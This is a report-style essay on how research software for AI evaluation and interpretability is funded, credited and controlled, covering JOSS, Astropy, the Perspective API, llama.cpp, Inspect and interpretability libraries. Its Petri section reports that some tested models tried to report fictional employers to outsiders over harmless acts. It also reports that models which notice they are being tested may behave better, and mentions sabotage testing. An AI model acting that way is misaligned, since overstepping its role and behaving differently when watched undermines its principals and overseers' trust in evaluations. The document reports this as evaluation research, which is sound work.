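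Abbas and colleagues conclude that the groups let the collection grow without losing quality. The arrangement suits volunteers, who get training and a finished piece of work to show an employer. But it ends when the test is ready, and the paper doesn't report how many volunteers came back to repair what they had written. UK AISI paid for the lasting part of the work, and Coefficient Giving supported the coordination of the volunteers.

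The paper itself shows how unevenly publication distributes credit. In the acknowledgements, its three authors thank four other people by name for their work as maintainers and project managers, and thank the outside contributors as a group. A hiring committee that counted papers would credit only the three authors.

### Turning a package into a paper

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), a free online journal that opened in May 2016, lets software developers publish a paper without doing separate research. Smith and colleagues explain the process using hdbscan, a data-clustering program that Leland McInnes submitted in February 2017.

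The submission was a short paper stored alongside the code. A JOSS paper summarises what the software does, lists its authors and main references, and links to the code. It cannot include new research results, which belong in an ordinary journal. An editor, Daniel Katz, found a reviewer, Zhao Zhang. An automated program opened a public page for the review on GitHub, a website where developers share code.

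Zhang then worked through a checklist. JOSS reviewers examine the licence, documentation and automated tests, and check that the software does what its authors claim. Authors and reviewers discuss problems on the public page, sometimes within minutes, while the authors change the code. Instead of rejecting a package that needs major changes, JOSS keeps the review open until the authors make them or withdraw.

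After the review, McInnes placed a permanent copy of the corrected software in Zenodo, a public archive, which gave it a permanent reference number called a digital object identifier (DOI). JOSS gives each accepted paper its own DOI and registers it with Crossref, whose records are used by citation indexes. Other researchers can then cite the paper like any other, and a committee that only counts citations will include these.

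This costs very little. At 100 papers a year, the original budget came to $6.03 a paper, which covered a $275 membership fee, $1 for each DOI and $19 a month for the website. Diehl, Soneson and colleagues (2025), in *The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)*, put the cost at about $5 for each of the 401 papers published in 2023. That figure excludes the work of editors and reviewers, which would be the largest expense if they were paid. JOSS (2026) reported in May that it had published more than 3,500 papers and had about 500 submissions in or awaiting review. It was also looking for a new editor-in-chief, an unpaid post that it expected to take up to a day a week.

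Until January 2026, JOSS expected a package to represent at least about three months of a developer's time. Its founding editor, Arfon Smith, explained in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* (2026) that AI could now produce some such packages in days or even hours. The journal now asks for evidence that the software matters to research and an account of the main design decisions. A project that began in private must spend at least six months in public before submission, with releases and open discussion of bugs.

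The new rules come closer to rewarding maintenance, since developers can't produce six months of public bug reports just before submitting. But the rules still reward work done before publication. Developers who stop maintaining their software once JOSS accepts their paper keep the paper and its citations.

### Citing the software itself

A JOSS paper works around a citation system built for articles. FORCE11, an international group of researchers, librarians and publishers, proposed changing the system itself. In its 2016 software citation principles, the group recommended that researchers treat software as a legitimate product of research and cite it as readily as a paper. A citation should credit everyone who contributed and carry a unique identifier that computers can read. The identifier and description should remain available even if the software disappears. The citation should also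 help readers obtain the software and state exactly which version the researcher used.

Stating the version matters especially for maintainers. If every user of TransformerLens cited its original 2022 release, the credit would go to Nanda, who has handed the library on to others. A citation to version 3.0 could list Larson and the others who rebuilt it. It would also record which loader produced the user's numbers.

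Practice was far from this when FORCE11 wrote its principles. James Howison and Julia Bullard of the University of Texas at Austin read a random sample of 90 biology articles and recorded each mention of software. They estimated that only 31% to 43% of mentions included a formal citation. Otherwise, a researcher might name the program in the text, perhaps with a web address or the company that sold it. These informal mentions seldom made clear who deserved credit, and citations to papers about software seldom gave the version.

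If every mention were a formal citation, citation indexes could count roughly two to three times as many. The study came out at about the same time as the principles, so it shows the problem they addressed but does not show whether they worked. It also covered only software that researchers mentioned, so it missed any program that nobody named, including many of the basic libraries on which other tools depend.

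### A job instead of a paper

Another remedy is to stop judging software developers by their papers. British universities had long employed people who mainly wrote research code, often as postdocs whose next contract could depend on publications they had little time to write. In 2012, people at a workshop run by the UK's Software Sustainability Institute began using the title "research software engineer" for this work. University College London set up a dedicated group the same year.

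A British research council later created fellowships for such engineers, and their professional association became the Society of Research Software Engineering in 2019. Engineers in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries have formed associations too. In alignment tooling, NDIF also uses the title "research software engineer".

A central university group can keep engineers employed between projects, which a single grant cannot. When one project ends, the university moves the engineer to another instead of ending the contract. The engineer can build a career on technical work, and the university keeps somebody who knows the code. The group covers its costs by charging research projects for its engineers' time. If it has ten engineers who each cost £80,000 and work 220 days a year, and projects pay for 80% of those days, it has to charge about £455 a day to break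 even.

The arrangement works poorly for shared tools. In this example, the group must sell 1,760 days a year, and its engineers spend those days on whatever the buyers want. Work on a library that 500 projects use but none fund must fit into the remaining days, alongside training and administration. Pay is also a problem, because a better title does not raise a university salary to what an engineer like Duong could earn in industry.

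A lasting institution that needs the tool itself can avoid the weakness. *pymatgen* (2026), a retrospective on a widely used library for analysing materials, describes software developed mainly by academic volunteers, who had to fit the work around papers and teaching. The Materials Project, a database of materials and their properties, supported the library by hiring development and engineering staff. Even so, the retrospective reports that maintenance funding remains hard to get because grant agencies strongly prefer new research.

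### Does credit make software last?

JOSS's growth shows that thousands of developers want a paper and will improve their software to get one. Many more packages now have a paper that other researchers can cite. Some developers probably finished and released code that would otherwise have stayed on their own machines, although a count of papers can't show how many. These benefits all come at or near the first release.

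Evidence on later years is thinner. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify 18,247 scientific software projects, then estimated which characteristics were associated with staying active longer. Projects that mentioned publications tended to last longer. This could mean that credit keeps developers going, but it could equally mean that good projects attract both papers and maintainers, or that longer-lived projects have more time to produce a paper.

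The same study found that projects with participants from government lasted longer, while newer projects with participants from academia had shorter lives. This fits the idea that steady jobs support maintenance better than citations do. However, the reason may be that government laboratories choose to work on basic infrastructure, which also tended to last longer.

Scientific projects outlived comparable non-scientific ones, which is hard to reconcile with the career argument, since it holds that scientists have unusually strong reasons to abandon software. Malviya Thakur and colleagues had excluded many small repositories, and an earlier study that included one-off scripts found that the median computational science project stayed active for only 15 days. But a script written for one paper hasn't failed if it is soon abandoned. Among projects that people meant to keep going, academic incentives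 have apparently done less damage than their critics suggest. However, Malviya Thakur and colleagues measured whether a project was still active, and the maintainers of an active project can still leave bug reports unanswered for months.

Recognition does matter to tool builders. The maintainers in *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* valued small private donations as a sign of appreciation but thought these did little to sustain a project. In AI, recognition could even shorten a maintainer's stay, because well-paying companies can more easily notice and hire a developer known for a popular library. More credit may therefore bring in new contributors while helping experienced ones leave.

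### Astropy, before and after the grants

Astropy began in 2011, when astronomers were duplicating one another's software. Erik Tollerud, one of its founders, had counted 14 packages for converting between astronomical coordinate systems. By July 2016, 191 people had contributed to the shared replacement, which had more than 215,000 lines of code. Most of the developers were students and postdocs working in their spare time.

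*The Astropy Problem* (Muna, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) estimated what the Astropy library would have cost to develop. A standard program that predicts effort from the amount of code gave 56 person-years, or about $8.5 million at $150,000 a year including overheads. That is $1.7 million for each year of the project. The developers had received one paper with roughly 400 citations, and Muna and colleagues guessed that nearly ten times as many people used the library as cited it. They argued that hiring committees ignored the work, and that it harmed developers' prospects by taking time from their own research.

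Demitri Muna wrote the paper as a protest and invited other astronomers to sign it. Its claim about careers is based on experience, not on a comparison of who got jobs. The $8.5 million also overstates the value of the unpaid work, since it includes code from staff at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates the Hubble telescope. But there is little doubt that Astropy had almost no money of its own. Astropy's paper had 400 citations, enough to help most young astronomers get a job, but it had not led to a single permanent Astropy post.

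Lack of credit was only part of the problem. NASA staff told Muna that they had to charge every dollar to a particular mission. Universities said their main task was education, and observatories said theirs was to run telescopes. Muna also heard second-hand that a senior reviewer for the US National Science Foundation had pointed out that astronomers kept writing software without funding. Each institution had a plausible reason to leave the funding to others, as the free-rider argument predicts.

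Astropy's funding has since improved. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave it about $900,000 over three years from 2019, and NASA later awarded about $600,000, also over three years. NumFOCUS, a nonprofit that manages money for scientific software projects, holds the grants, so no single observatory controls them. NumFOCUS's *Astropy receives 900k grant from Moore Foundation* lists keeping core team members "who may otherwise leave" as one of the Moore grant's aims.

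The project also credited people who arrived after the first paper by publishing further papers in 2018 and 2022. The latest, *The Astropy Project* (Price-Whelan, Lim and colleagues, 2022), lists the people who wrote or coordinated it, followed by maintainers and contributors in alphabetical order. A developer who joined in 2019 can therefore be credited as an author, which citing the 2013 paper would not do.

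Even with the new money, Astropy depended on few people. Between 2018 and late 2021, 44 of 234 contributors made 90% of the changes to the main library. One person maintained the part that reads and writes FITS files, the standard format for astronomical data. Price-Whelan and colleagues wrote that the project was finding its grants difficult to use. It needed engineers who understood astronomical software, and it did not want paid work to drive away its volunteers. It also needed people for many years, but the money suited short contracts.

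This is the best evidence that money alone may not buy maintenance. But it doesn't clearly show whether lack of credit was a problem, because an engineer might refuse a short contract however much recognition it brought. Some of the most dependable help came from people who already had jobs. In each period studied, the Space Telescope Science Institute employed 50–60% of the software engineers among Astropy's most active contributors. Its new James Webb telescope relied on Astropy, so their work on the shared library also supported the telescope.

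By late 2025, money was again the tighter limit. *Astropy Cycle 5 Funding Request Call* (Robitaille, 2025) invited proposals for up to $250,000 of NASA money and limited them to one year because future funding was uncertain. Requests totaled roughly twice the available money. *Cycle 5 funding wrap-up & closing thoughts* (Price-Whelan, 2026) reported that the committees had awarded $270,041.50 and turned down good ideas. At the $150,000 per developer per year that Muna and colleagues assumed in 2016, the awards would pay for fewer than two full-time developers for a year.

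The excess of proposals suggests that plenty of people will work on Astropy if somebody pays them, which counts against the strongest version of the career argument. But applicants chose what to propose, and Price-Whelan noted that some high-priority items on the project's plan had attracted no requests.

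## The view that companies control the tools others need

A third view of the shortage is that good tools usually exist inside companies, which maintain them because their own work depends on them. Outsiders get only what a company decides to release, and may lose it when the company changes its mind. For example, Anthropic's staff already had their own library, Garcon, when Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens for everyone else. If this view is right, more grants and better careers for maintainers would help less than their supporters hope, because companies would still decide who could use the best tools and models.

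### What a company can take back

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how fragile outside researchers' access to models can be. Meta's licence for its Llama models is revocable, and Meta could stop releasing models or attach stricter terms to the next one. When a researcher tests a model on a company's servers, the company may monitor the work or withdraw access, and the researcher often can't confirm that the model is the one the public uses. Tan and colleagues also object that volunteers' tests, datasets and tools often benefit companies that keep their own models closed.

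Code under an ordinary open-source licence is much safer to rely on than a service that runs only on a company's servers. If Anthropic stopped maintaining circuit-tracer, anyone with a copy could go on using, changing and sharing it, though somebody else would have to make repairs. A hosted service stops working when the company shuts it down. The worry about control is therefore most serious for hosted services and for the models themselves. It is hardest to assess for tools that companies never release, because outsiders don't know what they are missing.

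### Reasons to withhold and reasons to release

A tool that helps a company find faults in its models also helps it build the next model, so the company may not want rivals to have the tool. Outside users also cost money. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Perspective API, a free Google service that scores how toxic a comment is, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Even a small program brings bug reports from users whose computers are set up differently from the company's.

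Publishing tests raises further problems. The questions can end up in later models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Some content is also dangerous to release. A test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may have to include a correct answer for scoring, and a program that is good at coaxing models into harmful behaviour could help someone who wants to cause harm. These are good reasons to keep particular questions private, but they don't justify withholding the harness that runs them.

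Companies also have reasons to release tools. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) summarises earlier research on why companies join open projects: to cut development costs, to expand their market, or to make a neighbouring product cheap while keeping an advantage elsewhere. An AI company can also get improvements from outside researchers and hire people who learned its tools as students.

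A company that publishes its testing program may also gain credibility, because sceptics can rerun the test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits, on the principle that AI companies should not grade their own homework (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* similarly objects that the companies deploying AI systems do most of the analysis of them in private.

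### Petri's first seven months

Petri is a program for exploring how a model behaves in situations that nobody has tested by hand. The researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation, such as an AI agent that finds evidence of fraud at a fictional firm. A language model called the auditor then plans the test, writes the user's messages, and invents the results of any tools the model being tested tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so that researchers can read the most worrying ones first.

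Before Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it had used similar auditing agents on its Claude 4 models. UK AISI got an early version of Petri and used it to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said it released Petri because no single organisation could audit all the ways AI systems might fail.

The first published results covered 14 models tested with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report their fictional employer to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and warned that the comparison was complicated because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested. Anthropic had also chosen the scenarios, designed the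 scoring and built the top-ranked model, so a rival could reasonably discount the ranking even if Anthropic had produced it honestly.

Version 2, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), came out in January with 70 more seed instructions and a request for outsiders to contribute others. It was also designed to make the tests harder to recognise, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. A checker now reviews each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Together with more realistic seed instructions, this cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47.3%, which is equivalent to a drop from 30% of conversations to about 16%. However, the added realism also led some models to overlook the opportunity to misbehave that a test was built around.

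The checker's design resembled one in the auditing tools that Anthropic still kept to itself. Outsiders had a useful program but lacked some of what Anthropic's staff had.

Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, in May 2026. Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI had relied on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the transfer to its earlier donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

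Version 3, released at the same time, works with Bloom, another of Anthropic's open-source tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that a Petri user writes the scenarios, whereas a Bloom user describes a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the program generates scenarios to test for it. Generating scenarios also reduces the risk from publishing tests, because a researcher can create new ones if models have trained on the old ones.

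### How independent is Meridian Labs?

A neutral steward is an organisation that holds a shared tool and is independent of the companies or groups the tool is used on. When IT Brief Australia reported the transfer, it noted that developers, regulators and outside researchers think trust in test results depends partly on such independence.

JJ Allaire, who led the development of Inspect at UK AISI, co-founded Meridian in 2025. Allaire is also a visiting researcher at CAISI, according to the encyclopedia article *Joseph J. Allaire*. Allaire had earlier founded the software company Posit, and recalled in its *Data science hangout* being disappointed that the fate of proprietary software depends so heavily on the company behind it.

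Meridian is a 501(c)(3), the US legal category for charities, so it has no shareholders and Anthropic does not own it, but this does not establish who influences it. When Anthropic announced the transfer, it did not name Meridian's funders or board members, or say whether it would keep paying for Petri's development. The annual return that a US charity files lists its directors and total income, but the public copy usually omits donors' names, so it might not reveal whether an AI company was a donor.

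Some comparable nonprofits disclose more. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the organisations that pay it for work, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it also evaluates, though the list may leave out contracts under $30,000. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, which also works for AI developers, publishes its tax returns in *We are committed to transparency* and explains that it charges for this work so that it does not subsidise private companies. Readers need to know about such payments to judge a tester's results, even though taking a company's money does not necessarily make the tester biased.

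Meridian's best-documented ties are to governments. It develops Inspect jointly with UK AISI, and Petri's documentation, quoted in *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used*, describes the program as a collaboration between Meridian and AISI's Red Team. These ties are reassuring to someone worried about Anthropic's influence, but less so to a developer in a country that distrusts the British or American government. On this evidence, Meridian is legally separate from Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it is financially independent.

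The new owner also can't remove Petri's reliance on commercial models. Dish, an add-on that tests models inside real coding agents, works with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the example on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, uses Claude models as auditor, target and judge. The target and judge are both Claude Opus 4.6, so the model grades itself, as in Inspect's security example. Users can choose other models, as Anthropic did in January when it used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But each company can retire the model it supplies, and after that nobody could repeat the original scoring exactly.

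### The Perspective API closes

Researchers who used the Perspective API have already had this problem. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017 to score short texts for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, explaining that it is turning to "new challenges" as AI capabilities evolve.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate the models. Most of the rest tested the service itself, usually as a baseline for comparing other detectors.

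Much of the damage came before the closure, when Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A reader comparing two papers could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's update for a real difference between models.

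Outsiders could measure some of the service's biases but not explain them. One study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The service also flagged African-American English too often, and nobody outside Jigsaw could tell whether this came from the people who labelled the training examples, their instructions or the examples themselves.

These errors were particularly hard to notice when researchers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade its output. If a company removes every text that Perspective flags, and so discards a lot of harmless African-American English, the model learns less of the dialect and rarely writes it. Perspective then gives the model's output a good toxicity score, which does not reflect the loss of the dialect.

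Jigsaw was more open than most companies. It published some of its own evidence of bias, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the service's failures are well documented partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much. The service also outperformed academic models in realistic tests for hate speech, although Hartmann and colleagues rate its performance there as very poor. But the closure makes the older results impossible to check. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't score text from new models, so those models can't be compared with older ones on the same scale.

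They propose ten requirements for a successor, most of which would apply to any measuring tool.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record a citable version of the model, dataset and metric behind every result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how far people agree |
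| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from companies and from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define contested terms with the people affected, and record disagreement |
| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the fixes |
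| Sustainability | Spread funding so that one funder's exit cannot end the tool |

Some organisations already meet parts of this list. EleutherAI, a research group, gives each test in its evaluation harness a version number that goes up whenever a change would affect results. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it. Jigsaw could still do something similar. Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to release the models and labelling guidelines, and suggest that it hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Otherwise, researchers may move to another free company service. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, uses a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change what it measures without users noticing.

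### Hugging Face takes on llama.cpp

llama.cpp, a program that runs open models on ordinary computers, started outside any company, but a company later took it over. It isn't an alignment tool, but its maintainers, like those of TransformerLens, have to add support for each new model design.

Georgi Gerganov began llama.cpp in March 2023 and founded a company, ggml.ai, that June with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Their investment would convert into shares later, so it paid for time to work but provided no regular income. In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, and the code kept its open licence.

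Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 code changes that the project accepted up to March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65% of them in the earliest months but only about 30% by 2026. The companies whose models the program runs did little of the work. Among 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the model's owner contributed a median of zero, and owners made 6.7% of the changes overall. The project's core team and people with no known employer made most of the rest. Companies contributed more where they had something to sell. By 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA was making about half the changes to a part of the program meant to serve every brand of graphics processor, and at least one of those changes added a feature that works only on NVIDIA processors.

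Lee and colleagues argue that the takeover concentrates control, because Hugging Face now employs the core team and also runs the site where users find models and the scripts that convert them. It has an incentive to make its own site the easiest to use. This is a reasonable worry, but the data end a month after the takeover, so they show how Hugging Face could steer the project, not whether it has. The researchers also relied on code records and public statements rather than ggml.ai's accounts, so it is unclear how close the company was to running out of money.

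A tool may be safer with several rival backers than with a single friendly one. Hugging Face, for example, has some protection against outside control because its investors include Google, Amazon, NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, which compete with one another. It reportedly refused $500 million from NVIDIA to avoid having one dominant investor.

### Who pays the new owner?

Meridian's ownership makes Petri's results easier to trust, because Anthropic no longer has the final say over the scenarios and scoring used to compare its models with its rivals' models. Petri will also still have an owner if Anthropic switches to a private replacement. But Meridian still has to pay engineers. Petri was cheap to give away because its users run it on their own machines and pay for the models it calls. A new owner of the Perspective API would have had to provide servers as well as staff.

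Some of the work behind Meridian's tools was unpaid. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* lists Anthony Duong's contributions, which were largely unpaid. They include support for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent and one of the three agents that Dish can test.

Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost of a measuring tool, but they concede that no durable way to do this exists and do not estimate the cost. Founders Pledge lists a $63,000 grant for the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group whose common format for evaluation results CAISI has adopted. Transluce, which employs its own researchers and engineers, was trying to raise $11 million in funding for one year.

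AI companies have shared costs before. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. A neutral body, the Meridian Institute (a different organisation from Meridian Labs), administered the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum, which is the companies' own association, has since managed the fund, which helps to scrutinise the companies' products.

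Lee and colleagues suggest making companies do some of the work instead. Anyone releasing an open model above a certain size would have to supply tested code for running it on more than one brand of hardware. A similar rule for interpretability could require the company to supply the adapter that TransformerLens needs for each new model. That would have shortened the library's old queue of requests, although its maintainers would still have to review the adapters and fix everything else.

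## The view that little is missing

The three previous views all assume a shortage, which a sceptic can dispute. A tool whose users pay nothing may already have all the engineers it needs, and maintenance may go unfunded because it isn't worth the money. The sceptic can also point out that the free tools have improved a great deal in two years, that research methods change too quickly to justify investing in permanent tools, and that a young field finds good designs by having many libraries compete.

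### What has arrived since 2024

The best evidence for this view is the growth of Inspect. UK AISI counted just over 50 contributors in late 2024, about six months after it released the harness, and there were more than 240 by June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. UK AISI has also helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's CAISI adopt Inspect's sandboxes, which are sealed environments where an AI agent can run code without reaching outside systems.

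Other groups now build add-ons for Inspect as well as using it. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 of them. AISI wrote five and Meridian Labs wrote nine. The other twelve came from contributors including METR, Redwood Research, Transluce, the Vector Institute and several individuals. METR's add-on, Hawk, runs Inspect tests on rented cloud machines.

Inspect Evals has grown too, probably by about a third. It had more than 90 evaluations in September 2025, and AISI put the figure at over 200 in June 2026. But Inspect Evals' *About the Register* distinguishes more than 200 "tasks" from more than 120 "implementations", each of which can contain several tasks. The September figure seems to have counted implementations, which would make 120 the comparable number.

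UK AISI added its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026. The Playbook is a free guide to everything an evaluation team needs, in five parts:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework.
- Isolate explains how to match the strength of a sandbox to the danger of the test.
- Connect deals with the link between researchers and the companies whose models they call, where an organisation can keep records and control spending.
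- Run describes the researcher's own working machine, data and computing.
- Scale explains how to host the largest open models on a supercomputer.

The guide links to AISI's code where AISI has published it. A single researcher can use one part, and a government could use the whole plan to build its own institute.

Evaluators clearly have a good free harness. The record is weaker evidence about maintenance, because a count of contributors includes people who fixed only one line. In Astropy, fewer than a fifth of the contributors made most of the changes. Inspect also depends heavily on one government, as Olson would have predicted. The sceptic can fairly reply that users still get the tool.

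### Building for methods that may not last

Even a useful tool can be a bad investment if researchers soon stop needing it. Suppose a library costs £200,000 to build and £80,000 a year to maintain, and is worth £160,000 a year to its users. If they use it for T years, its net value is

(£160,000 − £80,000) × T − £200,000

The library breaks even after two and a half years. It loses £40,000 if the method behind it goes out of fashion after two years, and gains £200,000 if the method lasts five. These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder who expects methods to change every couple of years would be right not to pay for a polished library.

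Sparse autoencoders are a good test of this argument because researchers built so much around them. By early 2025, the SAELens library, the Neuronpedia website and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope all supported the method. DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks (listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field). In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" of models to work directly on problems that matter for safety.

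In 2026 other researchers questioned the premise behind sparse autoencoders, that single neurons are too muddled to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing what a model is doing takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its most famous examples of muddled neurons and that researchers can study a network without first training a second one to untangle it.

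Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. Both times it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

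Ten days later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change of direction much like DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting activations for problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

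A donor who committed ten years of funding to sparse autoencoder software in 2024 would be worried about that choice by now. The sceptic can add that good tools may even slow a field down, since a well-documented library makes it easy to keep using a method that should be dropped. Shone and Dunlap observe that most current interpretability tools rely on learned features, directions in the activations, or separate models that describe them, and that few work with neurons.

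### Which of the tools kept their use

How well each tool survived depended mostly on how closely it was tied to sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope is the most exposed because it consists entirely of sparse autoencoders, but DeepMind released a second version for newer models even after giving that research lower priority. SAELens is nearly as exposed, but Neuronpedia's news still included it in January 2026. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), writing in *Circuits Updates*, were still developing a new variety of sparse autoencoder at Anthropic and called the method a valuable tool.

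Neuronpedia, a website best known for autoencoder features, has adapted to serve a method that competes with them. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words that indicate what the model is representing at that point, using one fixed calculation per layer and no autoencoder. Its public demonstration runs on Neuronpedia.

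TransformerLens and NNsight were least affected by the move from sparse autoencoders back to neurons, since they let a researcher read or change any activation, including a single neuron's. TransformerLens dates from 2022, before sparse autoencoders became popular in language-model research, and a researcher returning to neurons can use it without waiting for anyone to train anything.

These are signs that people still develop and use the tools, but they don't show how many users each tool has kept. Neurons also haven't proved better than other methods at every task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

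The sceptic's argument is therefore a good argument against long-term funding for tools built around one method. It is much weaker against the underlying software that gives access to activations, runs experiments on large models or displays results. In the formula above, T is short for single-method tools but already at least four years for TransformerLens.

### Thirteen libraries

Interpretability researchers already have many software packages to choose from. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library for explaining language models and compares it with existing ones. The paper lists 13 existing libraries for the part of the field that studies a model's internal workings.

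| Task | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Read or change activations | TransformerLens, NNsight, NNterp, Neuronpedia |
| Train a model that finds concepts in the activations | SAELens, Sparsify, Overcomplete, ViT-Prisma |
| Label or display the concepts | Delphi, SAE-Vis |
| Evaluate the methods | SAEBench, AxBench, Pyvene |

The sceptic sees this as a healthy search for the right design. In 2022 nobody knew whether an interpretability library should rewrite each model, as TransformerLens did then, or use the model's original code, as NNsight and TransformerLens both do now. A funder who had picked one official library that year might have paid for years of work on a design that its own maintainers later replaced.

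That is a good argument for having two or three libraries in each row of the table. But most of the 13 don't compete, because they do different tasks, and someone who wants to get from a raw model to a labelled and tested concept needs a library from every row. Poché and colleagues object that these abilities are often split across packages, which complicates the work, and that documentation is sometimes missing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, similarly describe the tools for tracing how features interact as complex and scattered over several libraries. Both groups were introducing a library meant to solve the problem, so they had a reason to stress it, but the work they put into writing the software is better evidence of the problem than their complaints.

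Interpreto mostly connects existing tools. It uses NNsight to access a model's activations and takes most of its 15 ways of finding concepts from Overcomplete. One of its options treats each neuron as a concept, so users can follow the latest change of method without changing libraries. Reusing the two packages avoids a lot of duplicated code, but Interpreto now depends on their maintainers. If NNsight falls behind, the problem will also affect Interpreto's users, many of whom may never have heard of NNsight.

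### Apollo gives up its own framework

A similar search for evaluation harnesses has largely ended. Apollo Research had built its own lightweight framework and used it to run tens of thousands of test samples. On 13 November 2024, Apollo announced that it would drop the framework after a three-month trial of Inspect.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists several drawbacks of the switch. Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions, and it disagreed with some of Inspect's. A general tool would be more complicated than one made for Apollo's needs, and new features might take longer to arrive. Moving its existing tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs. But Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks, and it thought that problems such as secure sandboxing were better solved once for everyone.

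Apollo switched to Inspect partly because of the quality of its maintainers. They often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would have needed months to build, including secure sandboxes for agents and tools for tests that look inside a model. It was relying partly on future work, although UK AISI's later account of the switch suggests that Inspect already had these features. Apollo said it trusted the team to maintain the software for at least a few years.

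METR made the same choice. On the website for *Vivaria*, its earlier testing tool, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down development of new Vivaria features.

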